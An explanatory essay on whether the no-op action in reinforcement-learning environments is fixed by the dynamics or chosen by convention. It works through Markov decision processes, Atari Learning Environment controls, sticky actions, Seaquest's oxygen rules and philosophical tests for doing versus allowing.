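# Whether a reinforcement-learning environment's do-nothing action is natural or conventional

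## What a do-nothing action is, and what would make it natural

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated power grid. After each action, the environment changes and returns a number called the reward, and over many trials the agent learns to act in ways that collect more of it. The designer of an environment must list the actions open to the agent, and one of them often stands for doing nothing, such as leaving a joystick at rest, staying in place on a grid, or sending a command of zero to every motor. Programmers usually call this action a "no-op", for "no operation". A more general term is the null action, written ∅, which means the action that a designer or a method designates as doing nothing.

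A do-nothing action may reflect how the environment works, or only how someone drew up the list of actions. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, call the choice of a null action "quite natural" for many environments, but add that someone has to make that choice explicitly. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on limiting the side effects of AI systems, is more doubtful. She said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that toy environments usually have a no-op that makes inaction well defined, but "in the real world, doing nothing is not so well defined".

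### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and a table of transition probabilities. The entry p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

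Take a water tank that can be empty, half full or full, and that leaks half a tankful every minute. Once a minute an agent sets a pump to off, low or high. Low replaces exactly what leaks out, and high brings in twice as much. The level a minute later is then:

| Level now | off | low | high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | empty | empty | half full |
| half full | empty | half full | full |
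| full | half full | full | full |

Every probability here is 0 or 1. If the leak clogged at random one minute in ten, some would be fractions.

Suppose the agent earns one point for each minute that ends with the tank half full, and that γ is 0.9. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The best policy for the tank is to choose high when it is empty, low when it is half full and off when it is full. This earns a point every minute, worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

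Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [reward + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. With the tank half full, low has a Q-value of 10. Off forgoes the first point and collects everything after it, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the same goes for high.

### Four senses of doing nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean several things, such as being idle or leaving things unchanged. These usually go together in daily life, but not always. A driver who lets go of the wheel on a bend is idle, but the car leaves its lane. Similarly, the pump's null action could be off, which leaves the pump idle, or low, which keeps the water level unchanged.

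Suppose a driver with the cruise control on lets go of the steering wheel and takes both feet off the pedals. This is the neutral input, meaning no force on any control. The state still changes, because the wheels straighten and the car drifts out of its lane. To stay in the same place in the lane, the driver would have to keep pulling on the wheel, so an identity transition, a step that leaves the state exactly as it was, requires the driver to act. Letting go also differs from leaving the car to its autonomous dynamics, which are what it would do without any contribution from the driver. The cruise control is still holding the speed the driver chose earlier, and without that contribution the car would slow down.

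In the remaining sense, a do-nothing action is whichever action the designer labels as one. An engineer who builds a driving simulator with steering commands from −1 to 1 will probably list 0 as the no-op. But 0 could mean "point the wheels straight ahead", "keep the present angle" or "release the wheel", and on a bend these put the car in different places. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that change the world as little as possible, mentions a self-driving car that is about to enter a curve and will crash if it takes the do-nothing action.

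Another difficulty with identity transitions is that a state may have several or none. When the tank is empty, the off and low settings both leave the level unchanged, and when it is full, low and high both do. If the leak clogs at random, no setting is certain to keep a half-full tank half full.

This matters to any method that compares what an agent does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. An impact penalty, for example, deducts reward for changing the world relative to a baseline, which is the state or course of events used for comparison. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares Q-values for various goals after an action and after ∅. An agent that keeps the tank half full has a lasting effect on it if ∅ is off, because the tank would otherwise have drained, but has no effect if ∅ is low.

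### Relabelling and re-designation

One can change the names of the actions, or one can change which action counts as null. These are different operations.

Relabelling means renaming or reordering the actions without changing what any of them does. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, give an exact definition, which also allows new names for the states. It needs a one-to-one map f from old states to new ones and, for each state s, a one-to-one map g_s from the old actions to the new. The probabilities of every next state s′ and reward r must carry over:

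p(s′, r | s, a) = p′(f(s′), r | f(s), g_s(a)).

They prove that the optimal policies of the two processes then correspond one to one. An agent that could earn 10 points with the pump settings off, low and high can still earn 10 when the settings are renamed red, green and blue.

An action's name can be a poor guide to what the action does, as Joosten and Küfer's worked example shows. A newsvendor orders papers each day based on a forecast that may be wrong by one paper either way. To simplify the problem, Joosten and Küfer rename the orders so that 0 means ordering exactly the forecast number. Action 0 then means buying 10 papers on one day, 20 on the next and 15 on the day after, but someone who saw only the renamed version might well take it for the null action, an order of no newspapers.

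Re-designation keeps every action's name but assigns the symbol ∅ to a different action. The tank, the pump and the best policy stay the same, but any comparison with inaction may change. Relabelling changes the names while ∅ stays with the same action. If off was null and is renamed red, then red is null, and all the comparisons stay the same. The two are easy to confuse in code, where the no-op is often at position 0 of a list. If someone reorders the list intending only to relabel the actions, but this moves the no-op and the penalty still treats position 0 as null, they have re-designated the null action.

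### When the dynamics fix the null action

A null action is dynamics-fixed if a rule that uses only the states, actions and transition probabilities selects it, and still selects it under its new name after any relabelling. If the rule selects a in state s, it must therefore select g_s(a) in state f(s) of the relabelled process. "Take the action at position 0" fails this test. "Take the action that leaves the state unchanged" passes it wherever there is exactly one such action, and in the half-full tank it selects low.

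A sceptic could reply, with some justification, that this only replaces a conventional choice of action with a conventional choice of rule. "Take the action with the least predictable result" would also pass the test in many environments, but nobody would call that action doing nothing. Still, a rule leaves less freedom than a label, because whoever adopts it has to accept the action it picks in every environment.

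A symmetry of a process can prevent any rule from picking a particular action. A symmetry is a relabelling that turns the process into itself, which *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) calls an automorphism. Suppose a symmetry leaves state s in place but swaps actions a and b there. Then no rule can pick a in s and pass the test. The input is the same before and after the swap, so the rule must return a both times, but the test requires b the second time.

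In CartPole, a common test problem, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) points out that the problem has a mirror symmetry about the vertical axis. When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is upright, reflection leaves the state unchanged but swaps the two pushes, so neither push can be a dynamics-fixed null action. Once the pole leans, a rule can distinguish the pushes, for instance by picking the one towards the side of the lean, but that push is "left" in some states and "right" in others. In the wording of *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), different action labels then express the same functional role in different states. The idea that one button is the same action in every state therefore comes partly from the interface.

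The tank has such a symmetry too. Swapping empty with full and "off" with "high" leaves the table above unchanged, and the half-full state stays in the middle. So no rule that uses only the table can single out "off" in that state, although "off" is the only setting at which the pump is idle. The reward doesn't help either, because it treats empty and full alike.

A tank without a leak shows why. Suppose its three settings are "open the drain", "touch nothing" and "open the tap", and its transition table is the same as the leaky tank's. When nobody acts, the leaky tank drains, but this one keeps its level. The transition probabilities therefore do not, in general, determine the autonomous dynamics. For the newsvendor, they do not even distinguish one order from another, because the next state is always the next day, whatever the vendor orders.

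### Facts outside the model, and conventions

Off is the null setting of the leaky tank because of how the pump is wired. Facts outside the formal model, such as the hardware or the agent's body, may therefore fix the null action. This is a third possibility, between a null action that the dynamics fix and one that somebody merely chose. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna and her co-authors assume a special no-op with the same effect as "the agent being turned off" for that time step. Their model consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount. It has no off switch, so the assumption adds information about the machine.

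Other formalisms add this information explicitly. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) covers linearly solvable processes, in which the controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. The controller is penalised for the state it is in and for how far its choice departs from the "passive" dynamics, those of the system left to itself. Doing nothing adds no further penalty, but only because the modeller has specified the passive dynamics separately.

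Control theory has the same issue in continuous form. Let u be the flow from the pump, in units of the leak. The water level then changes at the rate −1 + u, and zero control lets the tank drain. If we instead measure the control as v = u − 1, the flow in excess of the leak, the level changes at the rate v. The possible motions are the same, but zero control now holds the level steady. The motion at zero control is called the drift. In *Geometry of Control-Affine Systems*, Clelland, Moseley and Wilkens (2009) accordingly study the set of possible motions together with one distinguished motion, which they treat as an additional part of the structure. In *The local structure of affine systems*, Aguilar and Lewis (2008) start from the set of motions alone and note that the drift and control directions that generate this set are "not uniquely defined".

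A null action is conventional if the designer could have chosen a different one without misdescribing the environment. Whether that is possible depends on what ∅ is supposed to mean. If ∅ means the setting at which the pump is idle, choosing low as ∅ would be wrong. If it means the setting that leaves a half-full tank as it is, choosing off would be wrong. But if ∅ is only the action that others will be compared with, the designer could choose any of the three settings.

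Some methods use a null action or a baseline in this last sense. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always does so, which is not idle because it hands over a decision at every step. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for insuring AI agents, defines side effects against a "null (or contractually identified no-op) action". For pricing, the contract also assigns each intended action a safe default, the option that serves the same intent while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. The operator may not choose that default after seeing the charge, because it could then pick whichever default made the agent's action look cheapest.

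## The Atari joystick at rest

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets an agent play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a test of general ability across many games, and it became one of the standard test beds of reinforcement learning. It is built on Stella, an emulator of the console. The agent sends an action, Stella advances the game, and the agent receives the new screen and any change in score.

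### Eighteen actions from five presses

The console's joystick can be left, centred or right, and up, centred or down, which makes nine positions. The player can hold each one with the fire button pressed or released, so there are 18 actions. The action table in the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the documentation for the current ALE, lists action 0 as NOOP, described as "No operation, do nothing". Action 1 is fire, actions 2 to 5 are the four directions, and the remaining twelve are combinations such as up, right and fire together.

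Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, count the no-op as one of six "basic" actions, alongside fire and the four directions. But the no-op contains no presses, while all the other actions consist of one, two or three. Adding it to another action therefore leaves that action unchanged, just as adding zero leaves a number unchanged.

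### The case for calling it natural

When a player lets go of the joystick, it springs back to the centre, leaving all the direction switches open. The fire switch is also open if the player's thumb is off the button. The emulator, Stella, treats each of these five switches as not pressed unless an event has closed it, as shown by the joystick code in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, a software package that includes part of Stella's source.

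Game programs follow the same pattern. A sample routine on AtariAge, a site for Atari hobbyists, tests the direction switches one at a time and skips a movement if its switch is open. It first sets the sideways speed to zero and changes it only if the player is pressing left or right.

This is a fairly strong case because the ALE's builders did not have to decide which input means "do nothing". Atari's engineers and the games' programmers had settled that decades earlier, for human players. Bellemare and colleagues wanted test games from an independent party for a related reason, to avoid experimenter's bias.

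In a few games, the transitions alone distinguish the no-op from the other actions. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games that stay frozen until the player presses something, with no screen change, no reward and no end to the episode. One of them, Trondead, starts on "any action", which must exclude action 0 because otherwise the game would never stay frozen. While Trondead is frozen, the no-op is therefore the only one of the 18 actions that leaves the state unchanged, at least as far as the screen shows, which makes it dynamics-fixed in that state.

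Once play has begun, the ball or the enemies keep moving whatever the player does, so usually none of the actions is an identity transition. In some games, such as Seaquest, a player who only waits will die. The joystick's rest position fixes the neutral input, but each game's programmer decides what that input does, and could just as well have let an object coast at its last speed when the player lets go.

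### Stick positions with the same effect

Many games ignore some of the stick positions. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives the example of Phoenix, where the only valid moves are left, right, down and fire. Up-left, left and down-left all produce the same move to the left. If the right-hand side works the same way, the nine positions have only four effects:

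| Effect in Phoenix | Stick positions |
| --- | --- |
| left | left, up-left, down-left |
| right | right, up-right, down-right |
| down | down |
| none | centre, up |

Four effects, each with or without fire, make eight actions, which is the size of the ALE's reduced action set for Phoenix.

Pushing the stick up in Phoenix therefore has the same effect as leaving it alone. Swapping the two actions is a symmetry of the game in every state, so, as with the two pushes in CartPole, no rule that uses only the transitions can select the centred stick over the raised one. The only difference is that the joystick's spring returns the stick to the centre. This hardly matters for most purposes, because two actions that always lead to the same states and rewards have the same Q-values. An impact penalty such as AUP, for example, is the same whichever of them is used as ∅.

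Some actions are duplicates only temporarily. Bellemare and colleagues mention that pulling the stick down does nothing in Beam Rider, and that the fire button has no effect while a bullet is in flight, which makes fire a second no-op until the bullet is gone. In their experiments with search algorithms, they compared the emulator's state after each action and kept only one action from every group with identical results. This procedure identifies the groups but not which one counts as inaction, though some methods count duplicates to find a baseline.

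The reduced lists of actions, called minimal action sets, depend on someone's judgement. The Farama Foundation describes them as the actions "judged 'minimal'" for playing a given game, and elsewhere explains that they exclude actions without an effect in the game. Taken literally, that would exclude the no-op too. But in Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, only left, right and fire have an effect, and *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) gives the size of the minimal set as four. The fourth action is the no-op, the only action without an effect that the designers kept.

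Of the 60 games that Farebrother and Castro list, 30 keep all 18 actions, while Freeway and Skiing need only three. An agent choosing actions at random will pick the action named NOOP on average once in 18 steps with the full set, but once in four with Breakout's minimal set. According to Castro, most software libraries use the minimal sets by default. In his experiments with DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, the choice of action set could greatly affect performance.

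### Paddles have no centre to return to

The argument from the spring fails for Breakout and for Pong, a table-tennis game. People originally played both with a paddle controller, a wheel whose angle sets the position of the bat on the screen. If the player lets go, the wheel stays where it is.

The emulator's paddle file in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2* represents the button as a switch that can be open or closed, like the joystick's button. It represents the wheel as an electrical resistance, which always has some value, and none of its values means "no input". A player who does nothing therefore still sends a signal, which depends on where the wheel was left.

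The ALE's designers therefore had to supply a no-op, which they did by making the actions relative. On paddle games, the Farama Foundation explains, every "right" action turns the wheel a little to the right and every "left" action a little to the left. The code fixes the size of the turn. The no-op is a turn of zero, which keeps the wheel at its current angle.

The actions could have named target positions instead of relative movements. Suppose the wheel's range runs from 0 to 100 and it now stands at 30. With relative actions, the no-op leaves it at 30. With target positions, the action that left the wheel alone would be "30" now and a different number after the next move. The midpoint, "50", might look like the neutral choice, and an agent that chose it as its null action would keep pulling the bat back to the centre.

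Action 0 means "release" on a joystick and "hold" on a paddle, though its number and name are the same for both. The paddle's no-op is partly natural, since a wheel also stays where it is when a person lets go. But this follows from what an idle player does, not from any special signal, and the ALE's designers could represent it only after choosing to describe the wheel by changes in its position.

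### How far the stick can lean before it counts

A real joystick does not jump between nine positions. The player can lean it by any amount in any direction, and the contacts inside it close only at some point along the way. Farebrother and Castro built a version of the ALE in which the agent controls this continuous movement. It is called the Continuous Arcade Learning Environment, or CALE, and it turns the agent's output into one of the usual 18 actions as follows:

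1. The agent chooses three numbers: a radius r between 0 and 1, for how far the stick leans; an angle θ between −π and π, for the direction; and a fire value f between 0 and 1.
2. The radius and angle give a sideways lean x = r cos θ and an upward lean y = r sin θ.
3. If x is above a threshold τ, the stick counts as pushed right, and if x is below −τ, it counts as pushed left. In between it is neither. The same test on y decides between up, down and neither.
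4. If f is above τ, the fire button is down.
5. Stella receives the resulting action, exactly as if the agent had picked it from the list of 18.

The agent does nothing whenever x and y both lie between −τ and τ and f is no greater than τ. Farebrother and Castro illustrate the threshold with a stick at r = 0.61 and θ = 2.53, or about 0.50 to the left and 0.35 upwards. This position counts as up-left when τ is 0.3, left when τ is 0.4, and centred when τ is 0.6, so it is an action at the two lower thresholds and a no-op at the highest.

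The size of the do-nothing region changes a great deal with τ. If an agent draws all three numbers uniformly at random, the chance that the stick counts as centred is about 1.12τ for thresholds up to 0.7, and the button stays up with probability τ. Above 0.7 the edge of the circle cuts into the region and the sum is a little longer. This gives:

| Threshold τ | Chance that a random stick position counts as centred | Chance that a random action is the no-op |
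| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 86% |

Choosing at random from the 18 discrete actions gives the no-op about 6% of the time.

Farebrother and Castro tried several thresholds with the learning algorithm soft actor-critic, in short training runs of 100,000 interactions and long ones of 200 million frames. Higher thresholds made the algorithm perform worse, and the researchers settled on 0.5 for the rest of their experiments. The larger do-nothing region may not be the only cause of the worse performance. A higher threshold also makes it harder to fire, and above about 0.71 it removes the diagonal positions altogether, because a stick confined to a circle cannot lean that far in two directions at once.

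Their choice of 0.5 also puts an untrained agent on the border between doing nothing and pushing right, because the algorithm begins training with its average action in the middle of each range, here a lean of 0.5 to the right and a fire value of 0.5. The agent's random variations therefore push it right more often than in any other direction.

The game is the same at every threshold, because Stella receives the same 18 actions. A stick at dead centre with the button up is a no-op for any τ, so in this sense the location of the do-nothing region is natural, but its size is conventional. The size was already conventional on the original controller, since Atari's engineers had to decide how far a player could lean the stick before a contact closed.

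### Opening a game with no-ops

Researchers also use the no-op to randomise how games start. The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so the same sequence of actions always produces the same game, and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence without looking at the screen. To prevent this, in 2015 DQN's developers began each test game with a random number of no-ops, from 0 to 30. According to Castro, 30 is still the default maximum in most implementations.

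The method works only if the game keeps changing while the player does nothing. If the no-op were an identity transition, which leaves the state unchanged, every game would still start from the same state, however many no-ops came first. The method also depends on a short wait being harmless. At 60 frames per second, 30 one-frame no-ops take half a second, which is probably too short to ruin many games.

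The first assumption is sometimes false. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) points out that opening no-ops have no effect in Freeway. They can also do little in Breakout, Bowling and Tennis, which stay frozen until the player presses fire, or in Bank Heist, which stays frozen until the player moves the stick. Some libraries have an option that presses fire automatically at the start of such games, but in Castro's comparison only one of three common sets of tools had it. With the other two, the agent has to discover that nothing will happen until it acts.

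An agent may have little reason to act. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues found that taking no action scored better than their learning agents, because it essentially avoided play and so lost no points. An agent that never serves in Tennis could make a game last forever, which is one reason the ALE can end an episode after a set number of frames.

### When a chosen no-op does not reach the game

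Random openings do nothing about the rest of the game, which remains deterministic. Machado and colleagues showed how much an agent could exploit this with a program called the Brute, which simply searches for good sequences of actions and repeats them. Their remedy was to make the controls slightly unreliable. With "sticky actions", the environment sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. If the agent chooses a at time t, the action that the game receives is

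A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, or A_{t−1} with probability ς,

where A_{t−1} is the action it received the time before. The standard value of ς is 0.25. In the game Asterix, this cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

An agent that has been moving left and now chooses the no-op will therefore keep moving left for at least one more frame a quarter of the time. The delay is usually short, because the ALE by default holds each choice for four frames and gives the new action another 75% chance of taking effect on each frame until it does. The no-op fails on all four frames with probability 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256, and if the agent then chooses something else, the no-op never reaches the game. If each choice lasted only one frame, the chance would be 1 in 4. The Farama Foundation explains that 0.25 was the highest repeat probability at which human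 testers noticed no lag in the controls.

Machado and colleagues use Q*bert to show why it matters that the agent can change its action. The player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to the no-op before it lands on an edge, and the old move will probably stop in time to prevent a jump off the pyramid. Here the no-op is a way to cancel an earlier command, and its effect depends on what that command was.

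A method that compares actions with ∅ can therefore no longer treat choosing the no-op as the same thing as having the stick at rest. After a move to the left, the predicted result of ∅ includes some chance of another move to the left. Predicting this result also requires the previous action, which must be part of the state if the process is to remain Markov. Conversely, an agent that has been idle and now chooses to move may stay idle for another frame.

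This applies only to some versions of the environment. In the Farama Foundation's naming scheme, versions of a game whose names end in "v5" repeat actions with probability 0.25 by default, and those ending in "v4" never do. Castro recommends that researchers state explicitly how such settings map onto the formal model. For the no-op, that would mean reporting at least the action set, the number of frames each action lasts and the probability of a repeat.

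## Games in which waiting is fatal

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, picks up divers and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. The submarine has limited oxygen and explodes if it does not surface in time. Whether a player who sends only no-ops from the start runs out of oxygen depends on where the submarine is. Farama's page on the game says that the oxygen falls at a constant rate "during the game", and *HackAtari* (2024), which presents modified versions of Atari games, gives the same description. Taken literally, this would mean that such a player runs out of oxygen wherever the submarine is.

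### An idle submarine

The source code of JAXAtari, a reimplementation of Atari games, contains explicit rules for oxygen and movement, though its numbers may differ a little from those of the original cartridge. Under these rules, a player who never presses anything is safe:

1. The submarine starts at the surface, where its tank fills by one unit every two frames, up to 64. Until the tank is full, the submarine can't move or fire, whatever the player presses.
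2. With the tank full, the submarine stays where it is. The sharks and enemy submarines travel in four lanes further down and never reach it. One enemy does patrol the surface, but only after the player has twice brought up six divers.
3. Oxygen falls only below the surface, so the player can wait forever.

It is different if the player dives first and then lets go:

1. The submarine keeps its depth, because only "up" and "down" change it.
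2. The tank loses one unit every 32 frames. A full tank lasts 2,048 frames, or 34 seconds at 60 frames per second.
3. An enemy may hit the submarine before then. But just below the surface, above the highest lane, nothing will.
4. Rising from the sea floor takes 95 frames. About a second and a half before the oxygen runs out there, it becomes too late to escape, and all 18 actions lead to the same end.
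5. At zero oxygen, the player loses the submarine and has three more in reserve. If the next one starts at the surface, as the first did, an idle player will lose only one.

A submarine that surfaces with fewer than six divers loses one of them, and in JAXAtari's code, the player loses the submarine if it surfaces with none. An agent that has dived and found no divers therefore loses a submarine whether it waits or surfaces. The rest of this discussion assumes that the agent has a diver on board.

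An agent can also suffocate while actively playing. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, studied "shields", programs that override an agent's action when it would break a safety rule. In their formal model of Seaquest, as in JAXAtari, oxygen falls only under water, but they modified the game to make it fall faster. Without a shield, an agent trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, avoided running out of oxygen in only 19% of training episodes. About a quarter of the time, it could no longer avoid running out. The agent was scoring points, but it didn't surface in time.

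Georgescu and colleagues also tried two algorithms that learn under a safety constraint. These agents never ran out of oxygen, but they played so cautiously that they earned an average reward of about 20, compared with 142 for the agent without a shield.

### Other games that do or don't wait for the player

In River Raid, the player steers a jet that is already flying along a river. *JAXtari* (2026) describes two dangers an idle player would face: the jet's fuel runs down continuously, and hitting a riverbank destroys it. Breakout, by contrast, stays frozen until the player presses fire, so a player who waits keeps every life but scores nothing.

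In Crafter, a survival game that Danijar Hafner released in 2021 for testing learning agents, the player's food, water and energy fall over time, and when any of them runs out, the player's health starts to fall too. Crafter has a no-op but lists "sleep" as a separate action, even though sleeping is about as close as people come to doing nothing in daily life. Sleeping restores energy, while a player who chooses the no-op stands still, awake, and gets more tired.

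A programmer can change the effect of waiting without changing the controls. *HackAtari* includes a version of Seaquest in which the oxygen bar stays full, so an idle player can no longer die from lack of oxygen. Another version adds gravity for the player, which presumably makes an idle submarine sink. In both versions, as in the original game, action 0 is a centred joystick with the button up.

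The word "neutral" in "neutral input" describes only the signal, so a neutral input can still be harmful. In one gridworld used to test impact penalties, for example, an agent that only waits gets switched off.

### Scores for repeating one action

Bellemare and colleagues tested a "Const" agent, which repeated one action for a whole episode. An episode ended when the game did or after five minutes of play. They tried every action in each of 55 games and reported the score of the best one, but didn't say which action it was. For comparison, they ran an agent that acted at random and five learning agents, which used the same algorithm but different ways of describing the screen or the console's memory.

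| Game | Best single action | Random actions | Best learning agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | 160 | 108 | 665 |
| Breakout | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| River Raid | 1,070 | 1,609 | 1,904 |
| Freeway | 21.0 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Boxing | −25 | −1.5 | 44 |
| Tennis | 0 | −24 | −0.1 |
| Journey Escape | 0 | −18,202 | −8,441 |

The table gives the score for the best action in each game, which was the no-op in some games, such as Tennis and Journey Escape. In the others, doing nothing can't have scored higher than the figure shown, because the no-op was one of the candidates. An agent that does nothing in Boxing therefore loses by at least 25 points, which is much worse than acting at random. In Breakout, the best action must have included fire, since the game would otherwise have stayed frozen at zero.

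The 160 points in Seaquest equal eight kills at JAXAtari's opening rate of 20 points each. In that code, the player also earns the points when an enemy rams the submarine, so the agent may have scored some of them by dying. A person who had never played Atari games averaged 156. An agent that took the same action 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random scored 451.

Bellemare and colleagues' experiments with search algorithms show why the danger of waiting is hard to notice. Their breadth-first search, which tried every sequence of actions but could look only about a third of a second ahead, scored 288 in Seaquest. On the sea floor, such an agent would not foresee its suffocation until more than a second after its last chance to escape. A more selective search, which could look up to five seconds ahead, scored 5,132.

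### Whose doing is the death?

One can attribute the idle submarine's death entirely to the environment. The game's program drains the tank, and it would have done so even with no agent connected.

But one can also say that the agent killed itself by waiting, since it had half a minute to press up and chose something else at every step. The Markov decision process fits this view better, because the next state depends on the chosen action and there is no separate category for omissions. A learning algorithm will lower its estimate of the no-op's Q-value after the agent suffocates, just as it would lower its estimate for "left" after the agent steers into a shark.

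Philosophers discuss the same problem as the difference between making something happen and allowing it to happen. Jonathan Bennett's *Negation and Abstention* compares two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In the first, a man pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the second, it is already rolling, and he could stop it by putting a rock in its way but doesn't. Everyone agrees that he makes the vehicle fall in the first story and allows it to fall in the second, and Bennett asks what that difference consists in.

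It can't be that the man is inactive in the second story, because he may be busy making a daisy chain. Bennett instead considers all the ways in which the man could have moved at the relevant moment, including staying still. In the first story, nearly all of them would have left the vehicle where it was, and only a few specific shoves would have sent it over. In the second, nearly all of them would have let it roll on, and only a few would have put the rock in place. Bennett's test, roughly, is therefore:

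- A person makes an outcome happen if nearly all the ways they could have moved would have avoided it.
- A person allows an outcome if nearly all the ways they could have moved would have led to it.

The test gives no answer if neither group is much larger than the other.

It also requires a way of measuring the two groups other than counting, since each contains infinitely many movements. Bennett proposes that two descriptions of a movement take up the same amount of space if they are equally specific. Each way of kicking the rock into the vehicle's path can then be paired with an equally specific kick that just misses. The movements that don't save the vehicle also include everything else the man might do, such as smiling or walking away, so they take up far more space.

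The test is appealing here because it needs no null action. It only compares the sizes of two groups of the man's options.

### The room full of dust

The best-known difficulty for the test involves keeping still. In Bennett's version, Henry is in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If he doesn't move for two minutes, the dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit, and something notable will happen. Any movement will prevent it. Since nearly all the ways Henry could behave avoid the outcome, under the test he makes it happen if he keeps still. Many critics find this absurd and think he only allows the dust to settle.

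Bennett accepts the result. He agrees that it is natural to say that Henry "allows" the dust to fall, but thinks the word is a poor guide. If a man kicks away a rock that would have stopped the vehicle, we can also say that he allows it to roll on, although he has clearly intervened. Bennett also suspects that people generalise from ordinary cases. Staying still usually has the same result as most other things a person could do, so people assume that someone who stays still allows whatever comes of it.

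His most persuasive reply changes the story so that Henry finds it almost impossible to keep still, and sweats and strains to do so because he wants the circuit to close. If he succeeds, it does feel as though he has made it close.

As Bennett partly recognises, this reply helps a rival theory at least as much. The philosopher Alan Donagan distinguished intervening from allowing by asking what would have happened if the person had not exercised their agency at all. If Henry has a terrible itch, he would have moved without an effort of will, so by keeping still he intervenes. If he is relaxed and comfortable, he would have stayed still anyway, so he merely allows the circuit to close. Donagan's test thus explains why the strain seems to matter, whereas Bennett's test gives the same verdict with or without it.

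Donagan's test has awkward cases too. Suppose a man feels a muscle spasm coming on that will make him shove the vehicle. He could suppress it but decides not to, and the vehicle goes over the cliff. By Donagan's test, he only allowed the vehicle to fall, but few people would be comfortable saying that. Bennett concludes that both tests capture part of how people think, and that we confidently say "allowed" only when they agree.

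A centred joystick is more like the comfortable Henry than the straining one, because the spring holds it in place. But applying Donagan's test to a program requires first knowing what would happen without the program's agency, which is what a null action is supposed to represent.

### Counting the actions in Seaquest

Bennett applies his test at the last moment when the person could usefully have acted. In Seaquest, this is the last frame on which the submarine can start rising and still reach the surface. Six of the 18 actions include "up" and prevent drowning, provided that the agent keeps rising afterwards. The other 12, six with "down" and six with neither, lead to drowning. Bennett requires one group to be far larger than the other, and two thirds hardly meets that standard. If a simple majority were enough, the agent would count as allowing itself to drown.

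In a hypothetical game with the same structure as the dust room, a bomb explodes if and only if the joystick is centred. Two of the 18 actions, the no-op and fire, leave the stick centred, and the other 16 prevent the explosion. By the same count, then, an agent that waits makes the bomb explode. By Donagan's test, the agent allows the explosion, because the stick would have stayed centred without the agent.

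The results depend on how the designer lists the actions. When the submarine is on the sea floor, "down" has no effect, so each of the six actions that include it does the same as one of the six that include neither up nor down. Merging these duplicates, as Bellemare and colleagues did in their search experiments, leaves six actions that drown the submarine and six that save it. In the bomb game, the outcome depends only on whether the stick is centred, so merging leaves two options. One of these two leads to the explosion, compared with two of the original 18, so the test gives no answer.

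Adding duplicates has a similar effect. If an engineer listed each upward action in Seaquest ten times, there would be 60 ways to rise and still only 12 ways to drown. Drowning would then look like something the agent made happen, though neither the game nor what the agent could achieve in it would have changed.

Relabelling actions can't cause this problem, because it doesn't change how many there are. A verdict based on the number of actions may therefore stay the same under any relabelling and still depend on a designer's choices.

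The length of the period considered also matters. When a submarine on the sea floor has just enough oxygen left to reach the surface, the agent must choose an upward action on nearly 90 frames in a row. Fewer than one sequence of actions in 10⁴⁰ does so, which makes drowning a very clear case of allowing. But suppose the submarine has a full tank and is only seven steps below the surface, just deep enough for the oxygen to fall. Upward and downward actions are equally common in the action list, so a typical sequence drifts up and down. If we ignore enemies, about 85% of all possible sequences over the next 2,048 frames reach the surface at some point. An agent that suffocates there has avoided surfacing, which most of its options would have led to.

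### Whether Bennett's own measure avoids the problem

Bennett has a good answer to the engineer who lists "up" ten times, because he measures movements instead of counting names, and ten names for one movement take up no more space than one. Merging actions that have the same effect doesn't undermine his account either, because leaning a joystick down and leaving it alone are different movements even when they have the same effect on a submarine.

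In this measure, however, he assumes that the agent has a body. At the last moment in Seaquest, a human player could scratch an ear, stand up or leave the room, and almost none of their possible movements would push the stick up, so a player who waits clearly allows the submarine to sink. In the bomb game, nearly all of the same movements would leave the stick centred, so a human player who waits also allows the bomb to explode. But by his count, a program that must pick one of 18 actions makes the bomb explode, even though the joystick sends the same signal as it does for the human.

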